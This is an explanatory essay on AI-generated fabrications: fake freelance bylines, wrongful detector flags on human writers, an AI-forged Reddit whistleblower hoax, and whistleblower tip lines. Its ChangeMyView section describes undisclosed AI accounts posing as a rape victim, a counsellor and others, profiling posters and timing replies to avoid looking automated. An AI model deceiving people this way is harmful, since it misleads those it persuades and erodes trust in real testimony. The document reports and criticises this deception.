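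*Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), published in the British trade publication Press Gazette, reports that at least six outlets had published Blanchard's work since April. The technology magazine Wired ran a feature on couples who marry inside games such as Minecraft, and Business Insider ran two personal essays. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, printed an article on the difficulties of journalists in Guatemala. Most of the stories quoted named people whom Press Gazette could not trace. Within days of the report, all six outlets had removed her work or begun removing it.

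Wired had caught the fake earlier without relying on its prose. According to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Blanchard could not supply the details that the magazine's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the story through two detectors, and both rated it likely human. Only a closer look at the details and further emails with Blanchard convinced the magazine that it was fabricated. Wired's managers admitted that the piece had skipped the fact-check and senior edit that first-time contributors normally get.

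Each published fake made the next one easier to place. Mashable and Fast Company followed up the Wired story, and Blanchard sent editors links to her earlier articles as proof that she was a working journalist. One editor she had pitched unsuccessfully had noticed her name pasted over the real authors' names on two academic papers. He said he might have believed her if he had seen her bylines first.

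### How editors found the fakes

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette's running list, suggests that Blanchard was not an isolated case. Business Insider later removed 38 personal essays over doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true. Four publications, including the Guardian, took down articles by the freelancer Victoria Goldiee after an editor in Toronto investigated her. Before either case, Press Gazette's reporting on fake experts had led publishers to remove or amend dozens of stories.

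The list can't say how common fakes are, because it records only the cases that came to light and nobody has counted the honest pitches alongside them. It is more useful as a record of how editors found out:

| Outlet | What exposed the fake |
|---|---|
| Dispatch | The town did not exist, and the writer could not produce her records requests |
| Wired | Payment details, then checks on the story's details |
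| The Local, Toronto | A doctor whom Goldiee claimed to have interviewed had never spoken to her |
| The Grind, Toronto | A writer who described the inside of two local restaurants turned out to live abroad |
| Mississippi Free Press | The name on the invoice did not match the byline |
| National Observer, Canada | A draft with no characters and only unnamed sources, then five detectors |

Detectors contributed to only one of the six discoveries. *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026) reports that in that case they flagged 80% of the draft as machine-written. The editor, Jimmy Thomson, also found that the *Washington Post* had linked the writer's name to a series of retracted articles.

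Prose can still help editors decide which pitches to check. Furedi asked his questions partly because the pitch sounded like a chatbot. The checks can also miss fakes. A fabricator with a bank account in the right name and a friend to answer the phone would pass most of them, and would not appear in the table, which includes only fakes that were caught.

### What happens to flagged submissions

Several outlets now screen submissions for AI text. Stacker (2026), a news wire that supplies stories to other publishers, announced that it would start doing so in the second quarter of 2026. The Grind's editors added detection software to their vetting after they suspected that seven articles they had commissioned were AI-written. Press Gazette has launched a checker, built with a software company, that works inside a publisher's own editing system (AOP, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling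 editors to check for AI-generated content*, 2026). Substack, a newsletter platform that many independent journalists use, lets readers do their own screening through a partnership with Pangram (CJR, *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, 2026).

Anna Moloney, who handles opinion pieces at City AM, a London business newspaper, describes how she screens submissions in *There should have been an op-ed here but you filed AI slop*. She runs a piece through a detector when its prose seems generic to her, and writes to the author if the software rates it 100% AI-generated with high confidence. In one week she questioned three authors. Most of the authors she has challenged immediately admitted using AI, usually adding that they had "only" used it to refine or shorten a draft. City AM is very unlikely to commission them again.

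These confessions are good evidence that most of City AM's flags are right, but an editor who has heard many of them may wrongly assume that every denial is false. Suppose a detector flags 100 submissions and is wrong about five. If 70 of the 95 writers who used AI admit it, 30 writers are left denying it, and five of them are telling the truth. The chance that a flag is wrong is therefore one in twenty overall, but one in six when the writer denies using AI.

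Editors rarely say what score they would accept. Pangram labels a text "AI" when it judges more than 80% of it to be machine-generated, according to Albergotti's analysis for the news site Semafor, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). The score is a share of the text, not the probability that the writer used AI, so a score of 40% doesn't mean the writer is probably innocent.

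Albergotti ran 310 guest columns from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* through Pangram, which labelled ten as AI and another 40 as partly AI. The ten "AI" labels are probably right, because Pangram's "AI" verdict is rarely wrong. The 40 "partly AI" labels are less certain. If Pangram wrongly flagged 2.8% of human columns as AI or partly AI, as it did with the 2022 admissions essays that Isley and colleagues tested, seven or eight of the 50 flagged columns would be entirely human.

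Editors also have reason to screen for accuracy. The University of Maryland's *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that machine-written articles were 8.2 times more likely than human ones to contain hallucinated (made-up) claims. In the three newspapers that Albergotti examined, the study found AI text in 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Guests wrote most of the opinion pieces with AI text, so it makes sense for editors to check guest columns first.

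What happens after an article is flagged as AI-written depends heavily on the outlet and the writer. In March 2026 the Australian news site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to the country's deputy prime minister, after a professor of AI complained that AI had written much of one. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes find better phrasing. Crikey bans AI but had never sent her its rules. The Saturday Paper, another Australian publication that bans AI, responded to her limited use by adding a note to her article.

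In August the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller published a column in the *Wall Street Journal* that Pangram scored as 100% AI. He said he writes everything with AI, and the paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the column. Gigot's test was whether the argument was the author's own and whether the author had "the standing and credibility to make it". The first half is sensible, and it would clear the nurse who had a chatbot tidy her grammar. The second half helps people who are already famous. A freelancer with no standing can't use it to defend a polished paragraph, even though she may have seen what she describes, while Druckenmiller was only giving an opinion.

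### Writers who say the flag was wrong

Sally McGraw, an American ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a prospective client a writing sample and learned by email that several detectors had flagged it. She told the client that she had written it herself and did not press the matter. NPR also asked the client for *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). The client confirmed the screening but said she had chosen someone else for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the sample and believes that the flag cost her the full job, but outsiders cannot settle that, and her only evidence is her word. Because of the flag, she has given up em dashes and certain sentence patterns, and she sometimes leaves out commas on purpose.

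In *My op-ed was flagged as AI. It wasn’t*, Jennifer Farr, who works in public relations, describes writing an article with a client on a shared screen during a video meeting, so the client saw it being written. A leading Canadian publication had approved the topic but refused the draft because a detector had flagged it. Farr doesn't name the publication or the tool, or say whether she offered the client as a witness. If the editor never asked how she had written the article, the client's account, the best evidence in the case, went unused.

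David Mingay, a visiting lecturer in the Maldives, and his colleague Aishath Nasheeda submitted a paper on a life skills programme in the islands' schools, declaring that they had used no AI. The journal's editor replied that software had judged the paper mostly machine-written, and referred to it by the title of an unrelated study about chatbots. In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay (2026) recounts asking twice whether the editor had the wrong paper. The editor insisted that he did not, told them to rewrite it, and then rejected it with no appeal.

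Mingay's counter-evidence was weak because he relied on ChatGPT's opinion that a human had written the paper, and a chatbot's opinion on authorship is close to worthless. But the journal's evidence may have been no better. Its report cited "near-perfect contextual continuity" and an absence of tonal shifts, which reads more like a chatbot's answer to a request for a verdict than a detector's output. The mix-up over the title is the strongest point in Mingay's favour, because it suggests that the editor may have judged somebody else's work.

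Kimberly Gasuras had been a news reporter for 24 years and did side jobs to support her local journalism in Bucyrus, Ohio. According to *AI detectors get it wrong writers are being fired anyway*, an older Gizmodo report, a client flagged her work with Originality.ai, warned her once and then stopped answering, and she lost the work. Her long career was evidence of her experience, but it couldn't show whether she had written a particular article herself.

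Only one of the flagged texts in NPR's report is old enough for its date to show that a person wrote it. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her 2019 book, and a detector gave 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors based on predictability tend to err on published work, because text from a language model's training data is unusually easy for it to predict. Journalists' old articles are online and may be in that data, so an editor who runs a reporter's earlier work through a cheap detector to learn what her own prose looks like could find it flagged.

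These writers are the few who learned why they had been turned down. Furedi doesn't reply to pitches that he thinks ChatGPT wrote. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* and doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." Rejecting work without an accusation does less harm to a writer's reputation, and it is what an overworked editor has time for. *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when Clarke had to close submissions temporarily. But a writer who gets no reply has no chance to offer her drafts as evidence, and her case goes unrecorded, so nobody knows how many human-written pitches editors have discarded as machine-made.

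### Who loses commissions

After their own close calls, two Canadian editors stopped inviting pitches from the public. Thomson, at the National Observer, told Krichel that he is now "far more skeptical" of any writer he hasn't come across or who hasn't been recommended by a trusted colleague. Nicholas Hune-Brown, who exposed Goldiee at The Local, also relies on writers he knows. He called the situation "pretty tragic" because a strong pitch used to be how people without a prestigious journalism degree got their first chance. Part of The Local's mission is to find such writers.

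Hune-Brown had good reason to stop. He wrote in The Local that an open call, which used to bring in a manageable number of ideas, had brought a flood of them from around the world. Goldiee's pitch had looked like one of the best.

Beyond these accounts, the evidence that editors commission fewer unknown writers is thin. In February 2026 Marina Adami, of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, published the replies of 45 freelancers and editors to an open call. Some freelancers blamed AI for losing work, while others had more work than before or saw no change. The respondents were not a random sample, and freelancers could also have lost work because budgets shrank or because clients replaced writers with chatbots, as some of Gasuras's did. Outlets could get a better measure from their archives by calculating the share of bylines that belong to first-time contributors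 each year.

Hune-Brown treats it as a red flag when a writer lives in a different country from the story. This is a good test, because it would have caught The Grind's restaurant reviewer and would not flag a reporter in Lagos who writes about Lagos. But editors who use it can easily become suspicious of a whole country. Hune-Brown believes that Goldiee is from Nigeria or lives there. A man who sent a suspicious pitch to The Tyee, the Canadian site where Krichel works, said on a video call that he lived in Nigeria. Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press, found that his fake columnists all seemed to be writing from abroad. A busy editor who remembers these stories may delete an honest pitch from Lagos.

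The Grind's editors also learned to watch for an eloquent pitch followed by awkward emails. That pattern can come from a fabricator who generates the pitch and types the replies, but also from a real reporter who writes in her second language, spends two days on the pitch with a friend's help and answers questions from her phone. The checks that caught Blanchard can also cast suspicion on honest reporters. Experts with no online profile are suspicious in a story about Disneyland, but villagers in rural Guatemala may well have none. A reporter whose government jails journalists may invoice under another name, and one whose bank can't easily receive foreign transfers may ask for an unusual payment method.

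None of this proves that editors have turned away a genuine reporter for these reasons, and she would rarely know if they had. The loss would matter most when no one else is offering the story. Readers lose little if an editor in London ignores one of twenty freelancers pitching a piece on inheritance tax, but no other pitch can replace one from the only reporter in a mining district who has spoken to the injured workers. The invented article in Index on Censorship did this sort of damage directly, because it took up space that a real Guatemalan journalist could have used to write about the country's journalists.

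### The editors' reply

Editors can fairly answer that suspicion protects these reporters too. By publishing Blanchard, Wired misled its readers and lowered the value of its byline. Published work is the main thing an unknown freelancer can show an editor who has never met her, and every fake that gets into print gives editors another reason to disregard that work.

Editors can also say that checking a stranger is ordinary journalism. It is no insult to call a new contributor's sources, ask for her notes or confirm her name. The Local now asks all its freelancers for annotated drafts, which link each statement to its source. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor at the technology publication Digital Frontier, began asking writers for identification from the people they had interviewed. That requirement would have stopped Blanchard, but a worker who is risking her job to talk might reasonably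 refuse to provide identification.

Such checks are much fairer than a detector score, because an honest reporter can pass them however she writes. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-founded Indicator, a publication about digital deception, discusses detectors in an article for the Reuters Institute. He thinks Pangram is solid for estimating how much of a newsroom's total output is machine-written, but he is "extremely worried" about people using it to judge an individual. He also built 588 machine-written samples to exploit the tool's weak spots, such as rhyme and archaic language, and Pangram classified 86% of them as human. When a reporter is under suspicion, he suggests that editors use several detectors, compare her past articles, talk to her about how she works and perhaps ask for a document history. Editors can do all of this with a first-time writer except compare past articles.

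These checks take time, and small outlets have little of it. Banseka Kayembe, who founded Naked Politics, a British site for young readers, told Press Gazette that limited resources make it harder for such outlets to vet what they publish. Her site had paid Blanchard £75 for the article, and an afternoon spent calling its experts could have cost more than that. Editors can avoid the expense by hiring writers they already know.

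## Invented witnesses: the food-delivery hoax and the ChangeMyView experiment

Margaux Blanchard and the other fake freelancers had to persuade an editor to publish them, but anyone with an account can post a fabrication on Reddit. Two sets of invented witnesses reached large audiences there between late 2024 and early 2026, and they are the strongest argument for doubting strangers by default.

### A confession from a public library

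On 2 January 2026 a new account named Trowaway_whistleblow posted a 586-word confession. The writer claimed to be a software engineer leaving a major food-delivery company he did not name, and to be posting from a throwaway laptop in a public library. He described a hidden "desperation score" for couriers. Couriers who immediately accepted every $3 order would score high, he said, and the software would then stop showing them better-paid ones.

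Paul Drecksler, who edits an e-commerce newsletter, lists the other allegations in Shopifreaks' *Developer for a major food app whistle blows on Reddit* (2026). The post claimed that managers called couriers "human assets" and that a $2.99 priority fee did nothing to speed up an order. The company had allegedly once tested delaying ordinary orders by five to ten minutes to make priority ones seem fast. The post also accused it of using money from a fee that sounded like a benefit for drivers to lobby against their unions, and of lowering a driver's base pay when its software predicted a generous tip, which meant the customer was subsidising the company.

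The post received more than 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments, and views on X passed 36 million, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026). Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive, replied that the post was not about his company and that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture (Pringle, *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim that a major delivery app gives drivers*, 2026). DoorDash also published a point-by-point rebuttal. Andrew Macdonald, an Uber executive, said he suspected that the story was "completely made up", and Grubhub said the claims did not apply to it either.

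These denials proved little, since a guilty company would have issued them too. The support the writer got from strangers was equally weak evidence. One commenter claimed to work for DoorDash and said several of the allegations were true, but nobody had verified that person's job either.

### How reporters exposed the source

Casey Newton, the founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, describes his exchange with the hoaxer in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. He messaged the post's writer through Reddit and got a reply nine minutes later on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the source sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name and face covered. The next morning the source sent an 18-page report, marked "Confidential" on every page, that seemed to come from a behavioural economics group at Uber.

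Newton admits the report fooled him at first. It was full of charts and formulas, like many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. But it supported every claim in the Reddit post, including ones that had nothing to do with its supposed subject. The later pages contained plans to find distressed drivers through their Apple Watches and listen for crying through their phones.

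The source's behaviour also bothered Newton. The man made frequent spelling mistakes, although the post had none. He mentioned that other reporters had the document, asked when Newton would publish, and could not suggest any colleague who might help explain it.

Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools embed in the images they make. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source replied "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also read the report for Newton and found mistakes. He said such companies write up narrow findings from experiments and do not put sinister plans in writing.

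Other reporters had similar experiences. The Verge's *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) describes the same badge and watermark. Alex Shultz of the newsletter Hard Reset also received an internal document, and the source disappeared when Shultz began asking whether it was authentic.

### What the text detectors contributed

The Verge also ran the post through several free detectors. Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram rated it likely AI-generated, while ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it human. Someone who used only one detector could have reached either conclusion. Pangram and GPTZero rarely flag unaided human prose, and the post was long enough for them to analyze, so a language model probably produced the wording.

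The detectors could not show whether the writer was an engineer. A reader quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* observed that someone frightened enough to use a library's Wi-Fi might also have a chatbot rephrase his post to hide his writing style. A real whistleblower who did that would get the same scores. The other checks differ in how easily an honest engineer could have failed them:

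| What reporters or experts found | Could an honest engineer have produced the same result? |
|---|---|
| Three text detectors flagged the post | Yes, by having a chatbot reword it |
| The source misspelled words in chat but not in the post | Yes, if he had help with the post or was typing quickly |
| The source refused to give a name or a colleague, then vanished | Yes, out of fear |
| The badge photo carried Google's watermark | Possibly, if he used Google's AI to cover his name |
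| Uber issues no badges with the Uber Eats brand | Only if Uber was lying |
| The report contained errors an insider would not make | Very unlikely |

The watermark is much better evidence than a text detector's score, because the software looks for a signal that Google's tools put there instead of guessing from style. The Verge first cited Gemini's comments on the look of the badge, then corrected its article to clarify that the finding depended on the watermark. Still, Gemini's message was that AI had "edited or generated" most or all of the image, so the photo could have come from an honest employee who asked Gemini to black it out.

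Uber's statement about its badges closes most of that gap. The company had an interest in discrediting the source, but thousands of its employees carry the badges every day and could have contradicted a false statement about them.

These findings show that the witness was fake, but not that every allegation was false. Harry Campbell, who founded a website for gig drivers, tested one allegation. He told Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve* that customers who pay for priority do get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders, so the post's account of priority delivery was verifiably false.

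Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, credits AI detectors and contact with Uber for revealing the scheme. The most important detector was the watermark check on the badge, which Newton ran only after the source had begun to worry him. Jones also notes that some news outlets had already given the allegations credibility. The reports exposing the post came three days after it appeared, and by then millions of people had seen it.

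The hoax also took up reporters' time. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator told Newton that fabricators can now send evidence good enough to need reviewing, on a scale that was not possible before, and that every hour spent on it is taken from real leads. In Newton's view, a long technical report used to be convincing because hardly anyone would forge one for a prank.

Invented figures can illustrate how much that matters. Suppose that one genuine insider in ten can send a reporter an internal document, and that one hoaxer in 500 used to forge one. Receiving a document would have multiplied the odds that the source was genuine by 50. If one hoaxer in ten now forges one, receiving a document doesn't change those odds until somebody has examined its contents.

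### Why so many people believed it

The post resembled things that delivery companies had really done. In February 2025 DoorDash agreed to pay $16.75 million to settle a case over drivers' pay brought by New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Her office found that from May 2017 to September 2019 the company had used tips to cover pay it had already guaranteed. According to Insurance Journal's *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers* (2025), if the company guaranteed $10 for an order and the customer tipped $3, DoorDash itself paid the driver $7. New Yorkers placed more than 11 million orders during that period, and about 63,000 workers stood to benefit from the settlement.

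Restaurant Dive reports that DoorDash did not admit the violations and that it had settled a similar case in Illinois for $11.3 million in November 2024. Uber once had a secret tool called Greyball for hiding from regulators, and the forged report included a section on "Greyballing".

Some details in the post were also nearly right. The writer mentioned a "regulatory response fee", and DoorDash (2026) confirms in its rebuttal that it charges a fee with that name in some places, but says the money covers the cost of complying with local rules. The allegation about tips was a slightly updated version of the one in the New York case. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group that represents New York's delivery workers, told Restaurant Business that the claims were disturbing because "they fit a pattern delivery workers know all too well".

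People who believed the post were reasoning from accurate knowledge of the industry, but they mistakenly took the match between its claims and what they knew as evidence that the witness was real. A hoaxer who has read the same news stories, or a chatbot trained on them, can easily invent an insider whose claims fit the record. It took someone who had worked as an engineer at such a company to see that the report was wrong.

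The tips case also shows the danger of dismissing such complaints on principle. Documented's *DoorDash to Pay Millions of Workers' Stolen Tips* reports that workers had claimed for years that DoorDash was siphoning off their wages before the attorney general's investigation vindicated them. Readers who assumed those complaints were invented would have been wrong about tens of thousands of people.

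### The ChangeMyView experiment

A year before the food-delivery hoaxer invented one witness and got caught, researchers at the University of Zurich invented dozens and kept them active on ChangeMyView for four months.

The researchers ran their experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to the author of any reply that changes their mind at least a little. According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their accounts took part from November 2024 to March 2025 without disclosing that a machine wrote the comments.

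The software discarded posts that a model could not answer without recent news and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model that the team had trained on earlier delta-winning comments wrote the replies. The software produced 16 candidate replies for every post, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that the reply would not look automatic.

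The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. More than half of these later disappeared because someone deleted them, which left 478 for the analysis:

| Condition | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on earlier winners | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

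By these figures, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers also compared the accounts with individual members and reported that the personalised comments were more persuasive than those of 98% of the forum's experts.

The comparison between AI and human comments is looser than the random assignment suggests, because the team randomised posts only among the three AI conditions. The human comments came from whoever felt like replying, and many of those people will have written one careless line. The comparison with experts deals with part of this problem. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and nobody followed up to see whether the new opinions lasted. Profiling the posters, which many people found the most disturbing part, made no detectable difference to the results.

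Later work supports the claim that models persuade well, but not the fear that they can quietly steer people over time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants talked to a human or an AI without being told which, and the AI was more persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income into conversations wherever they would not arouse suspicion. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Neither study tested invented personal histories.

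### Who the accounts pretended to be

The forum's moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The experiment's accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released after the experiment. In 657 of them, about 43%, the account claimed a social, professional or personal identity. Formal credentials were uncommon, at 4%, so the accounts relied far more on supposed personal experience than on qualifications. These counts are approximate because a language model did the labelling, and Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels on a sample of 100 comments. Still, the counts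 suggest that several hundred comments contained false testimony about a person who did not exist.

The researchers reported that no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. That is alarming, but it is weak evidence that nobody suspected anything. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing these fake accounts, which implies that members normally risk breaking a rule when they accuse an account of being fake.

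Reddit's administrators had also removed many of the accounts before the announcement for breaking the site's terms of service. The moderators listed 13 that were still active. Jaidka and Ahmed put the total at 34, so about 20 were already gone. The moderators do not explain how the administrators identified those accounts.

### The reaction

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the question was important enough to justify it. They added that a member of the team had reviewed every comment for harm. The moderators replied that people do not come to the forum to be experimented on. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. They objected that the team had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

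The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny of such studies, including coordination with communities beforehand. It also called the risks minimal and said it had no legal power to stop publication. Reddit made legal demands against the researchers, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The team never publicly identified itself, and the draft paper is no longer available at its original address.

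Critics worried about the forum as well as the people in it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. In the comments, one reader wrote that they would become unpersuadable if such accounts were common, because their willingness to change their mind depends on sensing a real person. Another asked whether people *should* trust the forum, since the experiment had only broken misplaced trust.

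### What suspicious readers can conclude

The second reader has a good case. Members of r/ChangeMyView regularly test strangers' arguments, and for four months they talked with AI accounts posing as survivors and counsellors. The public knows about this because the researchers disclosed it, which someone running a political campaign or a fraud would not do. The researchers used models from 2024, and inventing a moving personal history has become easier since.

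Newton caught his source in the food-delivery hoax because the man sent a badge and a report that Newton could examine. A more careful fabricator would have said he was too afraid to share evidence, and reporters would have been unable to confirm the story or expose it. A reader who sees thousands of upvotes on a post learns only that other people liked it, since few of those voters can have checked its claims.

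Those who prefer checking sources to judging prose can point out that none of the reporters who received the forged report is known to have published it as a scoop. Newton wanted a second source, and the story failed that test, so nobody had to decide whether it sounded like ChatGPT. He was as tempted by the story as any reader, since it was exactly the kind his newsletter covers, but his questions work however well a fabricator writes. Like the editors' checks on freelancers, they would also have let a genuine engineer prove himself, whatever his writing style.

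Each is right about a different kind of claim. Someone who accuses a company of rigging its pay is describing events that left records and involved colleagues, so a reporter can investigate. Someone who mentions a bad experience in a foreign hospital while arguing about health care has usually offered nothing to investigate. Readers can judge the argument on its merits and give the anecdote little weight. This is sensible with or without AI, because people could always lie on such a forum, but it is hard on real survivors, who may have only their account to offer.

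### Has the hoax hurt later complaints?

A company that faces a true leak can now cite the food-delivery hoax to cast doubt on it. However, no published report appears to describe a company, an official or a commenter using the hoax to dismiss a later, genuine complaint about delivery work.

The most prominent complaint that followed the hoax succeeded. Within weeks, New York City's consumer and worker protection agency, DCWP, reported that delivery workers had lost an estimated $550 million in tips after Uber Eats and DoorDash changed their tipping screens in December 2023. Since 26 January 2026 the city has required the apps to show a clear tipping option at checkout, a rule that both companies had sued to stop. The NYC Mayor's Office reported in *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* that workers had received more than $104 million in additional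 tips by July.

The hoax could do little to weaken that complaint, because the city had analysed the figures itself and did not need an anonymous insider. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* argues that the damage is subtler, because there is already plenty of evidence that the apps treat workers badly and spreading a dubious post confuses people about the documented failures. The person with the most to lose is a real engineer at a delivery company who has a true story but is afraid to show his badge. If readers have scrolled past his post since January because it reminded them of the hoax, there would be no record of it.

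## Tip lines and the reports that reach them

An engineer who is afraid to show strangers his badge can write to his company's hotline or to a regulator instead of posting on Reddit. Somebody's job there is to read what he sends, and a regulator can demand the records that would confirm it. These channels expose a lot of wrongdoing that auditors miss, but they now also receive a lot of machine-written text.

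### How frauds come to light

The best figures on tips concern people who cheat or steal from their own employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11% and anonymous senders 14%. These shares total more than 100%, presumably because some cases had several kinds of tipster.

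Organisations with a formal way to report fraud, such as a hotline, had a median loss of $100,000 per case, compared with $150,000 at organisations without one. Frauds typically lasted 11 months at organisations with a reporting system and 17 months at those without. Some of the difference is probably because well-run organisations are more likely to have hotlines.

The figures cover frauds that somebody discovered and an ACFE member chose to submit, so they don't show what share of all fraud a tip would catch. They also leave out harm that an employer does to other people, such as unsafe staffing. Tips may matter even more there, because an employer that saves money by understaffing a ward has little reason to look for the problem.

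Tipsters used web forms in 46% of cases, email in 34% and the telephone, once the most common channel, in 23%. Someone who answers a hotline hears a voice and can ask questions immediately, but someone who opens a web form sees only text that a chatbot may have written. Suspicion of AI authorship should matter less when the two people know each other. Among whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal channel, 32% told their direct supervisor, who would have little reason to doubt that they were real. The anonymous 14% are the most exposed to suspicion.

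### Tips to the US markets regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025 and awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists awards of over $255 million to 47 people the year before. The whistleblower blog post *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC then turned down all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year.

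Dividing the 48 awards by the 27,000 tips doesn't give a success rate, because awards come at the end of cases that can take years. The number of tips is also misleading, because two people sent about 12,000 of them, or some 33 a day between them, while everyone else sent about 15,000. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC doesn't say how they wrote their tips, and its report doesn't mention AI. The agency could set these tips apart by sender, which is a much safer test than prose style.

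### What happens to a tip on arrival

Suppose the nurse had sent her account to a health regulator instead of posting it on a forum. An official would first assess whether it falls within the regulator's remit, how dangerous the situation is and whether the message contains enough to act on. If it does, the official would ask her which ward and nights she meant, how many patients there were and who else was on shift, then check her answers against things she doesn't control, such as the hospital's rota, payroll and her colleague's account. By then it hardly matters whether a chatbot tidied her grammar, because payroll records show how many nurses the hospital paid to work that night.

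In *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, the SEC says its programme exists to encourage "specific, timely and credible" information. Some of the successful whistleblowers it describes kept helping after their first message. One group shared about $12 million after meeting enforcement staff many times. Another person explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. A fabricator would struggle to keep that up. The man behind the food-delivery hoax, for example, disappeared when a reporter asked for his name.

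The nurse's prose could hurt her most when officials sort tips. An official with thousands of tips to read probably has to judge many of them quickly, largely by their style. A tip that sounds like a chatbot wrote it is then at much the same disadvantage as her forum post.

### What whistleblower law asks

Legal protection for whistleblowers generally depends on what they reasonably believed. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or certain related offences. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or certain other failings. Neither test depends on who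 wrote the text of the report, and a belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

The nurse counted the patients and knew who was on shift, so she would have little trouble showing that her belief was reasonable. But in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the English Court of Appeal held that a protected disclosure also needs enough factual content and specificity to be capable of showing one of the listed failings. If her chatbot replaced "three nights a week" with a general complaint about dangerous staffing, the draft would lose the detail that the law protects. If the chatbot made up a near miss, that would be worse, because she would have no grounds for believing it happened.

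The SEC's award rules similarly require the information to come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. Because this requirement concerns the source of the facts, a polished tip can qualify.

These laws mainly protect people from retaliation. They don't require officials to believe a tip, so they offer no remedy when an official sets aside a true report because it reads like ChatGPT. British law also sets stricter conditions for telling the public than for telling an employer or a regulator, which gives the nurse another reason to report to the regulator rather than post on the forum.

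### Complaints drafted by chatbots

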